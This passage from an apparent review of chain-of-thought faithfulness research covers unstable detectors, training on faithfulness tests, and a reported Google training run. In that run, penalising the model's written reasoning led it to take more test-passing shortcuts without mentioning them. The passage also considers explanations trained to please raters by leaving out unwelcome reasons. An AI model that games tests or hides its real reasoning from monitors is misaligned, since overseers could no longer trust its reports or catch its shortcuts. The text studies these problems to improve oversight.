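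Detectors can be unstable too. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of detector on 14,996 chains of thought from eight models. The existing detectors did noticeably worse on new subjects, languages or models, and more than 80% of the instability in their verdicts came from random variation between runs. Combining four runs helped almost as much as using the paper's own, more elaborate detector.

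### Better explanations or better scores?

A model trained on a faithfulness test might learn to pass only that test. Sun and colleagues checked for this by training three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on one test and measuring them on others. For each science question or logic puzzle, they sampled several chains of thought and scored them on the chosen test. They then trained each model either to imitate the best one or to prefer it to the worst.

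Training on tests that edit the reasoning also improved scores on the unlearning test in 40 of 48 cases, compared with about 24 expected by chance. This is fairly good evidence that the training did more than exploit one test, because the unlearning test doesn't edit the text. The gains were small, though. On the science questions, training on the test that replaces reasoning with dots raised the unlearning score by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 83% of the gain from training on the unlearning test directly.

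Gains on one editing test didn't reliably reach the others. These are the scores for a Llama model on the science questions:

| Trained on | Cut off early | Mistake inserted | Replaced with dots | Reworded (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Cutting off | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Mistakes | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Dots | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
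| Rewording | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |
| Cutting off and dots, merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The first three columns of scores show how far the model's confidence in its answer falls after the edit, so higher is better. The last row shows a merged model, made by adding together the weight changes from two separate rounds of training. It did far better on three tests and worse on rewording. Across all the models, training on inserted mistakes worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases.

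One possible reason is that some of the training simply made answers easier to disturb. That would improve scores on the unlearning test and every other test except rewording, the only one that rewards an answer for staying the same. The training didn't just damage the models, since their accuracy rose on the science questions and barely changed on the logic puzzles. But a developer who reports gains only on tests that reward changed answers hasn't ruled out the possibility that the answers just became easier to disturb.

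Another doubt is that training may have made the explanations more plausible without making them more faithful. One question asked for a good way to improve health and supplied the fact that rest is good for it. Before training, a Qwen model chose "a spa trip" but wrote that the main benefit of spas was often aesthetic and might not improve health. After training, it chose the same answer and cited the fact about rest. The second explanation is more convincing, but the muddled first one may describe more accurately how the model chose. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that all these tests are stand-ins for faithfulness, with no known right answer to check them against.

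### When the reward makes honest reasoning costly

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could be penalised for admitting to a shortcut. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

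Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run unconnected to any released model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

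If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who had only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the training was working. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the text probably caused the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

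Training explanations to please readers could have a similar effect. Few people would give a high rating to "I agreed with you because you seemed sure" or "We counted your postcode against you." A model trained on such ratings could score higher by leaving those reasons out, without changing any of its decisions. Ratings are a less direct pressure than Google's penalty, so the effect might be weaker. But it would be harder to notice, because the explanations would look better to the people rating them.

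Hase and Potts also trained the reasoning directly, but their reward depended on what the model did when the cue was absent, so hiding a decisive cue made the reward harder to get. A developer who wants friendlier explanations could withhold the reasoning from the rater and have the model write a separate explanation for users. Training would then push the model to make that explanation pleasing, so the developer would still have to check it against the model's answers in altered cases, including cases that vary the factors readers would least like to hear about.
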